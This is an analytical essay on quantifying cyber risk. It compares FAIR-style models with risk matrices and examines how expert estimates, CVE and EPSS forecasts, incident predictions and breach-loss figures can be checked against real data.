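Supporters of these models mostly compare them with the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact whose cells run from green to red. ISACA's *Case Study*, which describes the move to FAIR at the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, reports that the security team found its own matrix biased and ambiguous and asked what "red" or "high" meant. CIS's *FAIR* argues that stating risk in money gives security staff and everyone else a common language. Hubbard and Seiersen note in *Calibrated Estimates* that some security experts will call a likelihood "medium" or "2" but doubt that anyone can judge it as a probability, even though "medium" is just as subjective and harder to prove wrong.

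An explicit model is also easier to correct. If tests show that 2% of attempts succeed instead of 5%, the company changes one number and reruns the simulation. Analysts can also check an expert's answers for contradictions. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Torres-Barrán and colleagues, 2019) fits a standard statistical curve (logistic regression) to an expert's estimates of how likely a harmful attack would be, given the infections already detected. If the expert says 2% with no infections and 5% with one, the curve implies about 12% with two. If the expert says 6% when asked directly about two infections, at least one of the answers should be reconsidered. This makes the estimates consistent, though all of them could still be too high.

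The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 mathematical analysis. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. This is partly because each cell covers a wide range. If "medium" means a 10% to 50% chance and a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, the medium-medium cell holds expected losses from $10,000 to $500,000.

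Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. A 45% chance of losing $900,000 rates medium for both likelihood and loss, and its expected loss is $405,000. A 55% chance of losing $110,000 ranks higher because its likelihood is "high", even though its expected loss is only about $60,000. Cox showed that when frequent risks tend to cause small losses and rare risks large ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Many security risks fit this pattern, since employees often click on phishing emails and criminals rarely shut down a whole company.

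Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for evidence on risk matrices in the oil industry, where they are common. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and narrowed 527 results to 30 that recommended matrices and demonstrated one. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. A summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers adds that the rankings can be arbitrary. For example, many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If 5 is worst, a risk scored 3 and 3 (product 9) ranks as worse than one scored 2 and 4 (product 8). If 1 is worst, the same risks score 3 and 3 (product 9) and 4 and 2 (product 8), but a lower product is now worse, so the ranking flips.

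A better design may help a little. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a matrix, used in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register, whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it to decide which risks were worse got 11 of 18 questions right, compared with the 9 expected from guessing if each question had two possible answers. Talbot defends matrices because they take little effort, which suits simple or urgent risks such as lifting heavy boxes, and because researchers have hardly studied whether they help people discuss risks.

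Cox convincingly shows how a matrix distorts known probabilities and costs, but security teams have only estimates. Overconfident ranges can change the expected loss sixteenfold, so replacing a matrix with a simulation removes the matrix's distortion but may leave a larger error from the estimates themselves.

### Whether anyone has checked the results

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed nearly three decades of attempts to quantify security. Verendel found that it was unclear whether most methods gave valid results, because few researchers had compared the results with data from real operations. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability engineering without evidence that those assumptions held for security.

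The Shostack + Friends blog post *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* argues that Verendel's hypothesis, that numbers can correctly represent security, is too broad. Nobody would claim that numbers can correctly represent health, but doctors still measure many useful things about it. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a company find out whether its estimated 1% chance of losing $10 million should be 4%.

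Later research gives some support to FAIR's structure. *SoK*, a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple statistics can produce the absurd result that companies spending more on security, or installing more updates, suffer more break-ins. A likely reason is that companies that attract more attackers, such as banks, also spend more on security. When researchers account for threat and exposure, measures of security explain an important part of the differences in break-in rates. So it makes sense to separate how often attackers try from how often they succeed, as FAIR does, but this doesn't show whether the numbers that experts supply are accurate.

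*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) explains why direct tests are rare. They require long studies with control groups, and the only possible control for a company is another company. Skilled attackers tailor their methods to each target, so the comparison may not mean much. The paper suggests judging risk management by the number of severe incidents, but a company can become safer while its loss estimates remain wrong.

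Franco, Künzler and colleagues (2023) report in *RCVaR* that their cost model was accurate on data that was not used to build it. They based the model on industry reports because they considered specialists' probability estimates expensive and prone to bias. Even if the model's cost estimates are good, they do not validate models that rely on experts' numbers.

The most relevant recent test covers only frequency. In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) used machine learning instead of experts' estimates for FAIR's loss event frequency. They used twelve weeks of security data on 110,924 computers at 23 organisations. Each week, they trained the model on all earlier weeks and predicted which computers would appear in a security incident the following week.

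Given one machine that had an incident and one that didn't, the model gave the first a higher incident probability about 90% of the time. The strongest predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before, so some incidents counted as new may have been continuations of earlier ones.

The model's calibration is harder to judge. Incidents occurred in only 0.134% of cases (each case is one machine in one week). Peters and Eian report an average gap of 0.094 percentage points between predicted and observed rates, which is about 70% of that average rate. The model's 99.87% accuracy is no more informative, because predicting "no incident" every time would have scored about the same.

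Weekly totals were much less predictable than the individual probabilities implied. On average, about 106 machines had an incident each week. If incidents on different machines were independent, the total would stay between about 86 and 127 in most weeks, but the observed rates correspond to totals from roughly 50 to more than 200. Peters and Eian calculated a dispersion of 37, which means that typical swings were about six times as large as they would be if incidents were independent. They suggest that the machines share risks the model doesn't capture, and warn that a model that assumes independence may understate the worst outcomes. They did not model costs, and some of the incidents may not have been confirmed break-ins.

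Sellers of risk models know that one company's results are a poor test of a model. Kovrr's *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) warns that a company can stay below its modelled expected loss for a decade, then exceed its one-in-a-hundred-years figure twice in eighteen months. The quiet decade would be weak evidence, since about 14% of companies in the earlier example would have no incident in ten years. But if the model were right and the losses were unrelated, the chance of two such large losses in eighteen months would be only about 1 in 9,000, so the company would have good reason to doubt its model.

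A vendor with many clients could run a much better test. If 500 companies each have a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year, about five should lose that much. If their cost ranges contain the actual cost only 60% of the time, about 20 should. One year's results could show the difference, unless a single attack hit many clients at once.

Models of AI-assisted attacks have the same structure and the same gap. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers planted false estimates in a model and gave it to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, who challenged three of them. This shows that a reviewer can catch some errors, but not that the remaining estimates match real outcomes.

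### Whether splitting the question helps

FAIR rests on the idea that people can estimate the parts of a problem better than the whole. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), using quantities that could be calculated by multiplying several simpler ones. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the answer was very large and people were very unsure of it. For more familiar quantities, it often made estimates worse. Annual cyber losses are uncertain, but the experiments did not cover rare events, and there seems to be no published test of whether splitting improves estimates of security incidents.

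Splitting a risk estimate into factors can make it more or less accurate. If an expert's estimates of three factors are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. That is better than a direct estimate that would be off by a factor of five, but worse than one that would be within a factor of two. The least certain factor also limits how accurate the product can be. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about how it would change probabilities.

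A clearer advantage of splitting is that analysts can check some of the parts separately. In *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues propose measuring the chance that an attack succeeds by having teams attack a test network and counting how many get in. They acknowledge that the teams may differ from real criminals, who might give up and look for an easier target. Even a rough measurement could expose a bad estimate of the chance of success, whereas nobody can run a similar experiment on a company's total annual loss.

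Multiplying the average of each part also gives the wrong answer when the parts depend on each other. For example, a company might face four attempted attacks a year. Novices make 90% of the attempts, succeed 1% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. Skilled groups make the other 10%, succeed 40% of the time and do $5 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is about $804,000, almost all of it from the skilled groups. An analyst who multiplies the four attempts by the average attacker's success rate (4.9%) and the average attacker's damage ($590,000) gets only $116,000. Di Tizio and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the risk for each skill level separately and adding the results.

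Ignoring dependence can also make an estimate too high. Redondo and colleagues assume that different types of attack are independent. If a company faces four types and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a year, independence implies a 19% chance that at least one will. But if all four would succeed only in a year when the company neglects its defences, the chance could be as low as 5%, though all four would then succeed together. Franco and colleagues multiply together up to eleven adjustments for a company's characteristics. Two increases of 50% raise the estimated cost by 125%, even if both reflect the same badly run IT department. Wang and colleagues extended FAIR with a Bayesian network, which can represent such dependence, but Peters and Eian point out that it still needs inputs that are hard to estimate and check.

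The other common failure is to leave out a source of risk. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* covers only attacks on catalogued software flaws and acknowledges that many break-ins start in other ways, such as phishing, stolen passwords, configuration mistakes or a compromised supplier. A company that treated its result as the total risk would be assuming that these other kinds of break-in pose no risk.

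Adding an "everything else" category doesn't fully solve the problem, because people underestimate what they haven't listed. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked car mechanics how likely different causes were when a car failed to start. On average, the mechanics gave a 22% probability to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When those other causes were listed separately, their probabilities added up to 44%. The higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate, since naming a cause may make it seem too likely, as vivid details did in the survey about stolen research. A team can at least look for the problem by asking some of its experts, without showing them a list, for the chance of any costly incident next year and comparing their answers with the model's total.

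## Checking frequency estimates against incident data

If a company estimates its chance of a costly cyber incident at 2% a year when the true figure is 5%, it will plan for an average of one incident every fifty years but have one every twenty. No company has enough data about itself to detect that error.

### How many firm-years a check needs

A firm-year is one firm observed for one year. Suppose an analyst collects n firm-years from firms that all estimated a 2% annual chance of an incident, and plans to reject that estimate if there are too many incidents. The analyst wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the estimate if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 5%.

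With the normal approximation, avoiding false alarms means putting the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the number of incidents expected at 2%. Noticing the higher rate means putting it 0.842 standard deviations below the number expected at 5%. Both hold when

0.02n + 1.645 × √(0.0196n) = 0.05n − 0.842 × √(0.0475n)

where 0.0196 is 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.0475 is 0.05 × 0.95. Dividing by √n and rearranging gives

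√n = (1.645 × √0.0196 + 0.842 × √0.0475) / 0.03 = 13.8

so n is about 190.

The approximation slightly understates the data needed, because incidents come in whole numbers. With 190 firm-years, an exact binomial calculation requires a threshold of eight incidents, since seven or more would occur 8.9% of the time at a 2% rate. A threshold of eight gives a false alarm 3.8% of the time but detects a true rate of 5% only 74% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 226 firm-years and a threshold of nine.

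Detecting smaller errors, or errors in estimates for rarer events, takes far more data. By the same approximation, distinguishing an annual incident rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 1,400 firm-years of data, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.5% takes about 2,000.

A single firm would need two centuries of data to check its own estimate of a 2% annual chance of an incident, and its computers and attackers would change in less than 20 years. A decade without an incident would be weak evidence for the estimate, because the probability of such a decade is 82% if the annual chance is 2% and 60% if it is 5%.

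An insurer with 2,000 such clients would expect 40 incidents a year at 2% and 100 at 5%, so one year of data could distinguish the two rates if the incidents were independent. A regulator that receives incident reports could do the same if it also knows how many firms had no incident. But a correct average doesn't show that the estimates for individual firms are right. Checking those takes a couple of hundred firm-years of data for each group of clients with similar estimates.

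Correlated incidents make the data less informative. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms in the same year, n firms observed for that year are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent firm-years. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. At a 2% rate, it means that news of an incident at one firm raises the chance at another from 2% to 3%. Yet 1,000 firms are then worth 91 independent ones, 10,000 firms are worth 99, and no number of firms is worth more than 100. The insurer cannot reach 190 in a single year, however many clients it signs up. With 1,000 clients, it needs three years, assuming that one year's incidents are unrelated to the next's.

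### Forecasts of recorded vulnerabilities

Few security forecasts are publicly scored against what happened. The best-documented exceptions are forecasts of how many software vulnerabilities will be added to a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, forecasts the number of new CVEs each year, with a range. Most vulnerabilities never lead to an incident, but the yearly total is large enough that luck hardly affects it. If 50,000 vulnerabilities arrived independently, chance would typically move the total by less than 1%.

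| Forecast by FIRST | Central estimate | Range | Recorded | Recorded total compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 48,150 to 49,972 | 6% to 10% higher |
| 2026, made in February | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | 97,664 by 14 November | 64% higher so far |
| 2026, revised in June | about 66,000 | none reported | 97,664 by 14 November | 48% higher so far |

The 2025 forecast comes from FIRST (2025), and the initial 2026 forecast comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The actual count for 2025 varies by source. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives 49,972, a figure from the leader of FIRST's forecasting team. Quinn's *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (2026) gives more than 49,100. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites 48,150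 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which is also the source of the 97,664 figure for 2026.

FIRST's range contained all three figures for 2025, though the highest was only 28 below the upper limit. *Cybersecurity teams brace for surge in global CVEs in 2026* (Williams, 2026) reports that FIRST put its error for the year at 7.48%, which implies a total of about 49,180. The forecast was more accurate than simply repeating the 2024 total of a little over 40,000, which would have been nearly a fifth too low.

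Bitsight's *Stating the Obvious* gave a rival forecast for 2025, with a 95% range of 48,675 to 58,956. That range contains two of the three totals, so whether the forecast was right depends on which count is used. SC Media reported a machine-learning forecast of 46,886, made during 2025, which was below all three totals.

After the near miss, FIRST adopted a new model that aims to capture the range of possible outcomes as well as get the central estimate right. It allows more room above the estimate than below it (FIRST (2026)). The upper limit of its 90% range for 2026 is almost four times the lower limit. A range that wide doesn't much help a security team plan how many people to hire, but relying on the central estimate alone would have been worse. Abdullahi (2026) and Jørgenrud (2026) both reported in November that the 2026 CVE count had passed 100,000.

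The year's total may exceed even the wide range. On CVE.ICU's count, it will stay within the range only if new records average fewer than about 420 a day from 14 November to the end of December. They had averaged about 310 a day over the year up to 14 November. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, counted only 57,883 records in the first eight months. If the two counts are comparable, new records averaged more than 500 a day from September to mid-November.

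By spring, FIRST's forecasters had seen that the estimate was too low. In May, Jerry Gamblin of the forecasting team found 20,293 new CVEs in the first four months' records against a forecast of 13,873, an overshoot of 46.3% (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). News reports then quoted this percentage alongside the published median of 59,427 (e.g. Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). But the percentage doesn't measure the error in that median, because Gamblin's monthly forecasts add up to only 43,757 for the year. If the published median had the same monthly pattern, it would imply about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the overshoot would be about 8%.

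Gamblin's retrained model projected 65,632 new CVEs for the year, and the count passed that well before mid-November. The model assumed that the pace of publication up to April would continue. It projected 5,499 for August, but Google's researchers counted 10,740 that month, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover vulnerabilities. That change had barely begun when the model was retrained, so the four extra months of data did not help to anticipate it. In May, Gamblin had put AI's share at under 1%, while warning that it could become important in the second half of the year.

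### Probabilities of exploitation

A company also needs to know which of these vulnerabilities attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), another FIRST project, uses a statistical model that learns from past exploitation to estimate the probability that someone will exploit each one within the next 30 days. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025) describes the scores as based on evidence such as whether an exploit is available or attacks are under way. The scores change daily, and the 1 May 2026 set that Gamblin used covered 329,934 vulnerabilities.

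An EPSS score of 40% means a 40% chance that someone, somewhere, attacks the flaw. That isn't the chance of a break-in at a particular company, which may not use the software at all, so an analyst can't put EPSS scores straight into FAIR as a loss event frequency.

People who use such scores to choose what to fix usually care about coverage and efficiency. Suppose 1,000 vulnerabilities score above a chosen cut-off, and attackers exploit 300 of them in the next 30 days, along with 100 that scored below it. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that scored above the cut-off, here 75%. Efficiency is the share of vulnerabilities above the cut-off that attackers exploited, here 30%. Coverage and efficiency measure only how well the scores rank vulnerabilities, because dividing every score and the cut-off by five would change neither.

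The outcome for a single vulnerability can't reveal poor calibration, so analysts can check the whole list at once. Each score is a probability of exploitation, and the scores add up to the expected number of exploited vulnerabilities. If 1,000 high-scoring vulnerabilities averaged 40%, for example, the expected number would be 400, and 300 would be too few.

There is more reason to trust the order of EPSS scores than the exact percentages, and the order is enough for deciding which patch to install first. If security companies detect only half of all exploitation, a model trained on their records will give scores about half the true probabilities, but the order may still be nearly right. A general rise in attacks has a similar effect until the model is updated. Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in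 all of 2025.

In 2025 Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring proposed a metric, published by the US standards agency NIST, that needs the percentages too. Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a vulnerability at some point in the past. As Huang and colleagues give the formula, it is

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁e₁) × (1 − w₂e₂) × … × (1 − wₖeₖ)

Each e is the vulnerability's EPSS score at the start of a 30-day window. Each w is the share of that window that has passed, which is 1 for every window except perhaps the last. If a vulnerability scores 2% in twelve complete windows, the chance that it was not exploited in any of them is 0.98¹², or 78.5%, so LEV is at least 21.5%. If the true probability was 1% per window, the correct figure would be 11.4%.

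LEV can also be too high when the scores are well calibrated in each window. Imagine a group of vulnerabilities that all score 2%, where attackers exploit the same 2% of the group in every window. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the chance that a given vulnerability was exploited during the year is 2%, but the formula gives 21.5%. The "at least" in the formula therefore holds only if the scores adjust as a vulnerability goes month after month without an attack. EPSS scores do change as evidence accumulates, but how much LEV overstates the probability depends on how far they fall for vulnerabilities that aren't attacked.

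Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that attackers succeed against a component of, for example, a solar power system. They take the highest of the EPSS score, the LEV value and a third figure, which is 1 if the vulnerability appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and 0 if not. They chose the highest value to be cautious about safety. But the catalogue shows only that someone exploited the flaw somewhere, so using a value of 1 means assuming that a successful attack on this particular system is certain. The resulting estimate can help a power company decide what to protect, but it would overstate the company's expected losses.

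### Predicting incidents from monitoring data

Peters and Eian's 2026 framework comes closer to what a company wants to know, because it predicts incidents on the company's own computers. As described in the previous section, their model ranked machines well, but its weekly totals varied far more than they would if incidents were independent. Its inputs are a machine's exposure, its vulnerabilities, the security controls protecting it, the threats the monitoring system has detected, and the previous week's incidents. A model trained on all 23 organisations generally did better than separate models for each, so firms seem to gain from pooling their records even when they only want predictions for themselves.

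A security team could use the ranking to pick out high-risk machines. Among the machines with the highest predicted probabilities, about 23% had an incident the following week, averaged over different cut-offs, compared with 0.134% of all machines.

Peters and Eian also report the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. The average was 1.00, the ideal value, but weekly values ran from 0.72 to 1.30. If a machine's predicted odds of an incident are ten times the average, its actual odds are about five times the average at a slope of 0.72 and about twenty times at 1.30. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, but they still affect a company acting on one week's predictions. In one week both ranking and calibration got markedly worse, and Peters and Eian suspect a temporary change in attackers' behaviour, in the organisations' systems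 or in how analysts handled incidents.

Because the study observed about 79,000 machines in a typical week, an average correlation between machines of only about 0.0005 is enough to produce the swings in the weekly totals. With that correlation, the study's 952,770 machine-weeks give an estimate of the overall incident rate that is only as precise as one from about 26,000 independent machine-weeks.

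Dependence matters even more when a company estimates the risk to a service. In Peters and Eian's example, a business process needs four working machines and has two spares, so it fails if incidents hit at least three of the six. If each machine has a 1% chance of an incident in a given week and the incidents are independent, the process fails in about one week in 51,000. If an attacker who reaches one machine always reaches all six, it fails in one week in 100. The probability for each machine is the same in both cases, so checking each machine's probability would not reveal a 500-fold error in the risk to the service. Peters and Eian set out ways to model such dependence but left testing them for later work. Twelve weeks of data would also be too little to check how often large incidents occur.

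### Models compared with experts

No published study seems to have scored security experts and a data-driven model on forecasts of the same incidents. Murphy and Winkler's Denver experiment made a similar comparison for temperatures, and a security version would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could ask staff at organisations like those in Peters and Eian's study which machines will have an incident in the next week, then score the answers when the week is over.

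The 2026 vulnerability count allows one informal comparison between an expert's forecast and a model's. In March, Roger Grimes of the security training company KnowBe4 noted that CVEs were on pace for about 57,000, close to FIRST's median, but predicted more than 100,000 because of AI (Grimes (2026), in *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*). The total exceeded 100,000, as Grimes predicted, so the model's median was far too low.

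One correct prediction is weak evidence that experts are better, since many people make predictions about AI and readers remember the ones that come true. Gamblin, also an expert, wrote in May that the year's growth was "not a vulnerability explosion". Still, a person can see a reason why a pattern will break, which a statistical model can't do because it only extends patterns in its data. This is a reason to start with a model's forecast and let experts adjust it, as long as they record why and someone scores both the original and adjusted forecasts.

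### Under-reporting and changing counts

All of these checks treat recorded incidents as the true count. If firms notice or report only 40% of their incidents, a true rate of 5% a year appears in the records as 2%. Collecting more data would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. If better monitoring then raises the share to 60%, the recorded rate rises from 2% to 3% without any extra attacks. A forecast based on the earlier records would then look too low, even if it correctly assumed that attacks would stay constant.

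The same problem affects models trained on the records. Peters and Eian warn that missed detections may systematically bias their data, and that leaving out unmonitored machines may make the total risk look too low. If detection works badly on one type of server, the model will rate those servers as safe. It will still pass a calibration test, because the undetected incidents are missing from the test data too.

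Insurance claims are less prone to underreporting, since a firm has to report its loss to be paid. But policyholders don't claim for losses below their deductible, and claims also rise when insurers sell more policies. Peters and Eian cite a rise of about 40% in reported cyber insurance claims in 2024, but we can't tell how much of that came from attackers without knowing how the number of policies changed.

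Changes in record-keeping can sharply raise vulnerability counts. GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that GitHub had already listed under its own system. VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they published 4,339 more records than a year earlier, and many of the flaws were not new. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the surge to both changes in reporting and AI-assisted discovery.

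Counting only exploited vulnerabilities removes much of the backlog problem, but the totals still depend on the source. For the first eight months of 2026, Google's researchers counted 141 and Zero Day Clock counted 674. Google counted vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in that period. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues and dates each vulnerability by its first listing, so old flaws can appear as new entries. The US government had added 324 to its catalogue by 27 November, up from 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). A forecast of 300 exploited vulnerabilities for the year could therefore look much too high, about right or much too low, so forecasters need to name the source that will be used to check it.

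Dividing one count by another can mislead too. Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, about 0.26% of that year's CVEs, and 141 in early 2026, about 0.24% of the CVEs recorded in those months. The risk per vulnerability seems to have fallen slightly, even though the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose. But Zero Day Clock declines to calculate this percentage, largely because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers. Recording old flaws adds to the total and lowers the percentage without making any company safer.

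Analysts can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists by comparing them. Suppose an insurer knows of 60 incidents among a group of firms, a regulator knows of 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The regulator's list contains half of the insurer's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 100, though the two lists together contain only 80. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The estimate will tend to be too low because large incidents usually appear on both lists and intrusions that nobody has noticed appear on neither.

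## Checking loss estimates against final costs

Checking cost estimates is harder than checking frequency estimates, which is mostly a matter of counting incidents at enough firms. A few incidents are so expensive that adding one to the data sharply raises the average. The bills for a single incident can arrive over several years, and people who agree on what happened may still disagree about which costs to count.

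### How far the mean lies above the median

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from public sources such as breach notices, company filings and lawsuits. For 2015 to 2024, the median reported loss was $603,000, and one incident in twenty cost more than $32 million. The mean was about $14 million, 23 times the median. A company that multiplied the median loss by the number of incidents it expects each year would underestimate its expected annual loss by the same factor.

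Losses like these are usually modelled with a lognormal distribution. One with that median and 95th percentile has a mean of about $11 million, a little below the actual mean, so it fits these losses fairly well. In that distribution, about 11% of incidents cost more than the mean, and the most expensive 5% account for 78% of the total cost.

This means the average loss becomes stable only after a very large number of incidents. The standard deviation of the lognormal is about 18 times its mean, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 20% of the mean requires about 8,500 incidents. By comparison, distinguishing a 2% annual incident rate from a 5% one took about 190 firm-years of data.

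A small sample also usually gives an average that is too low. If a security team knows of twenty incidents, there is a 36% chance that none of them is among the most expensive 5%. In that case, even if the team judged the cost of every incident perfectly, the average would be about $2.6 million, less than a quarter of the true mean.

The tail also depends on the size of the company, as Cyentia's figures show.

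| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | 95th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 25 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | 26 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 34 |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | 121 |

A typical incident costs the largest companies about six times as much as the smallest, but a one-in-twenty incident costs them 29 times as much. An expert who knows what incidents cost at mid-sized firms and scales the whole range up by a single factor will badly underestimate the worst losses at a multinational.

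Even the median is hard to establish. In Cyentia's trend model, it rises from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, and the 2024 figure is nearly five times the median for the whole decade. That figure is hard to reconcile with the same study's 2024 medians by incident type, which are $3.2 million for ransomware, $1.3 million for other system intrusions, and $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse. The overall median could be $2.9 million only if most of the recorded losses came from ransomware or equally expensive incidents. An expert asked for "the cost of an incident" could defend any of these numbers, so the question needs to specify the type of incident.

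The data mostly cover direct costs that show up in public records, so Cyentia considers them conservative. But small losses are less likely to become public, which biases the figures upward.

Losses vary widely even among the largest cyber events. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covered 103 of the largest events from 2015 to 2019, which cost $18 billion in total, or about $175 million each on average. The median was $47 million. Five events cost more than $1 billion each, and a single malware campaign, NotPetya, caused nearly a fifth of the total.

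### Why cost per record misleads

Cyentia's earlier studies found that larger breaches tend to cost more, but not in proportion to their size. Losses therefore do not follow the common shortcut formula, which multiplies the number of records a company holds by an average cost per stolen record.

Suppose one breach exposes 1,000 records and costs $500,000, mostly for investigators and lawyers, and another exposes 10 million records and costs $20 million. The costs per record are $500 and $2, for an average of $251. Using that average for the larger breach gives an estimated loss of $2.5 billion. Dividing the total cost by the total number of records gives about $2.05 per record instead, which puts the smaller breach at around $2,000. Neither average gives a useful estimate for both breaches, even though both averages were calculated from them.

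The shortcut also predicts no cost when no records are stolen. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world without exposing personal data. Delta Air Lines' chief executive put the cost to the airline at $500 million, according to Fortune (2024).

An average cost per breach avoids the arithmetic problem but is still a poor guide to any one company's costs. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's latest average as $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. The $6 million average is ten times Cyentia's median and less than half its mean.

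### Early estimates and later figures

The best-documented case is the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for much of the US health system. As a listed company, its owner, UnitedHealth Group, had to update investors every quarter. It first forecast the attack's cost in April, as an amount per share (UnitedHealth Group, 2024). Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth Group posts $1.4B loss in Q1 amid Change cyberattack fallout* (2024) gives that forecast in dollars. ABC News' *UnitedHealth has a strong second quarter* (2024) covers the July revision, and Becker's *UnitedHealth posts $6.1B profit in Q3* (2024) covers the October one. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports the year's actual costs.

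Several firms estimated what insurers would pay for the CrowdStrike outage. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, published a range within a week. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) also reports an estimate from the insurer Parametrix, and Carrier Management (2024) reports one from the insurer Coalition. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter published its estimate in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024).

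| What was estimated | First estimate | Later or rival estimates | Final or latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare: UnitedHealth's total cost in 2024 | $1.35 to $1.6 billion (UnitedHealth, April 2024) | $2.87 billion (UnitedHealth, October 2024) | $3.09 billion (UnitedHealth, January 2025) |
| Business disruption part, per share after tax | $0.30 to $0.40 (UnitedHealth, April 2024) | $0.60 to $0.70 (UnitedHealth, July 2024) | $0.77 (UnitedHealth, January 2025) |
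| Direct response part, per share after tax | $0.85 to $0.95 (UnitedHealth, April 2024) | | $1.83 (UnitedHealth, January 2025) |
| CrowdStrike: insured losses worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion (CyberCube, July 2024) | $270 to $960 million (Coalition); $300 million to $1 billion (Guy Carpenter, August 2024) | Not known |
| CrowdStrike: insured losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $540 million to $1.08 billion (Parametrix, July 2024) | | Not known |

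UnitedHealth's costs for 2024 were 1.9 times the top of its first forecast range and 2.3 times the bottom. News reports tend to quote the top, $1.6 billion, as the original estimate, which makes the error look smaller. The top of the range was only 19% above the bottom, which left little room for unexpected costs. Both parts of the cost roughly doubled, so no single overlooked item explains the error.

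The forecast was worse than the totals suggest, because it included $872 million in costs that UnitedHealth had already recorded by the end of March. The company forecast another $480 to $730 million for the rest of the year, but those months cost $2.2 billion, three to nearly five times as much. The October forecast implied about $410 million for the final quarter, and the actual cost was $633 million.

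Healthcare Dive (2025) described the $3.1 billion as final, but a year later UnitedHealth Group took a further charge of $799 million for what it called "Final Cyberattack Costs", bringing the total to at least $3.9 billion. It would be unfair to count this charge against the first forecast, which covered only 2024, but a security team estimating the cost of an attack would want to include such later charges.

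Even this total leaves out what the attack cost everyone else. Many hospitals and doctors could not get paid while the systems were down, and UnitedHealth lent them $9.0 billion in 2024. They had repaid about $6.2 billion by the end of 2025, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Form 10-K*. The loans cost UnitedHealth little if repaid, but their size gives some idea of the disruption outside the company.

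UnitedHealth made these forecasts after the attack, with full access to its own accounts, though its need to reassure investors may have encouraged optimism. A security team that estimates the cost of an attack before it happens has far less information.

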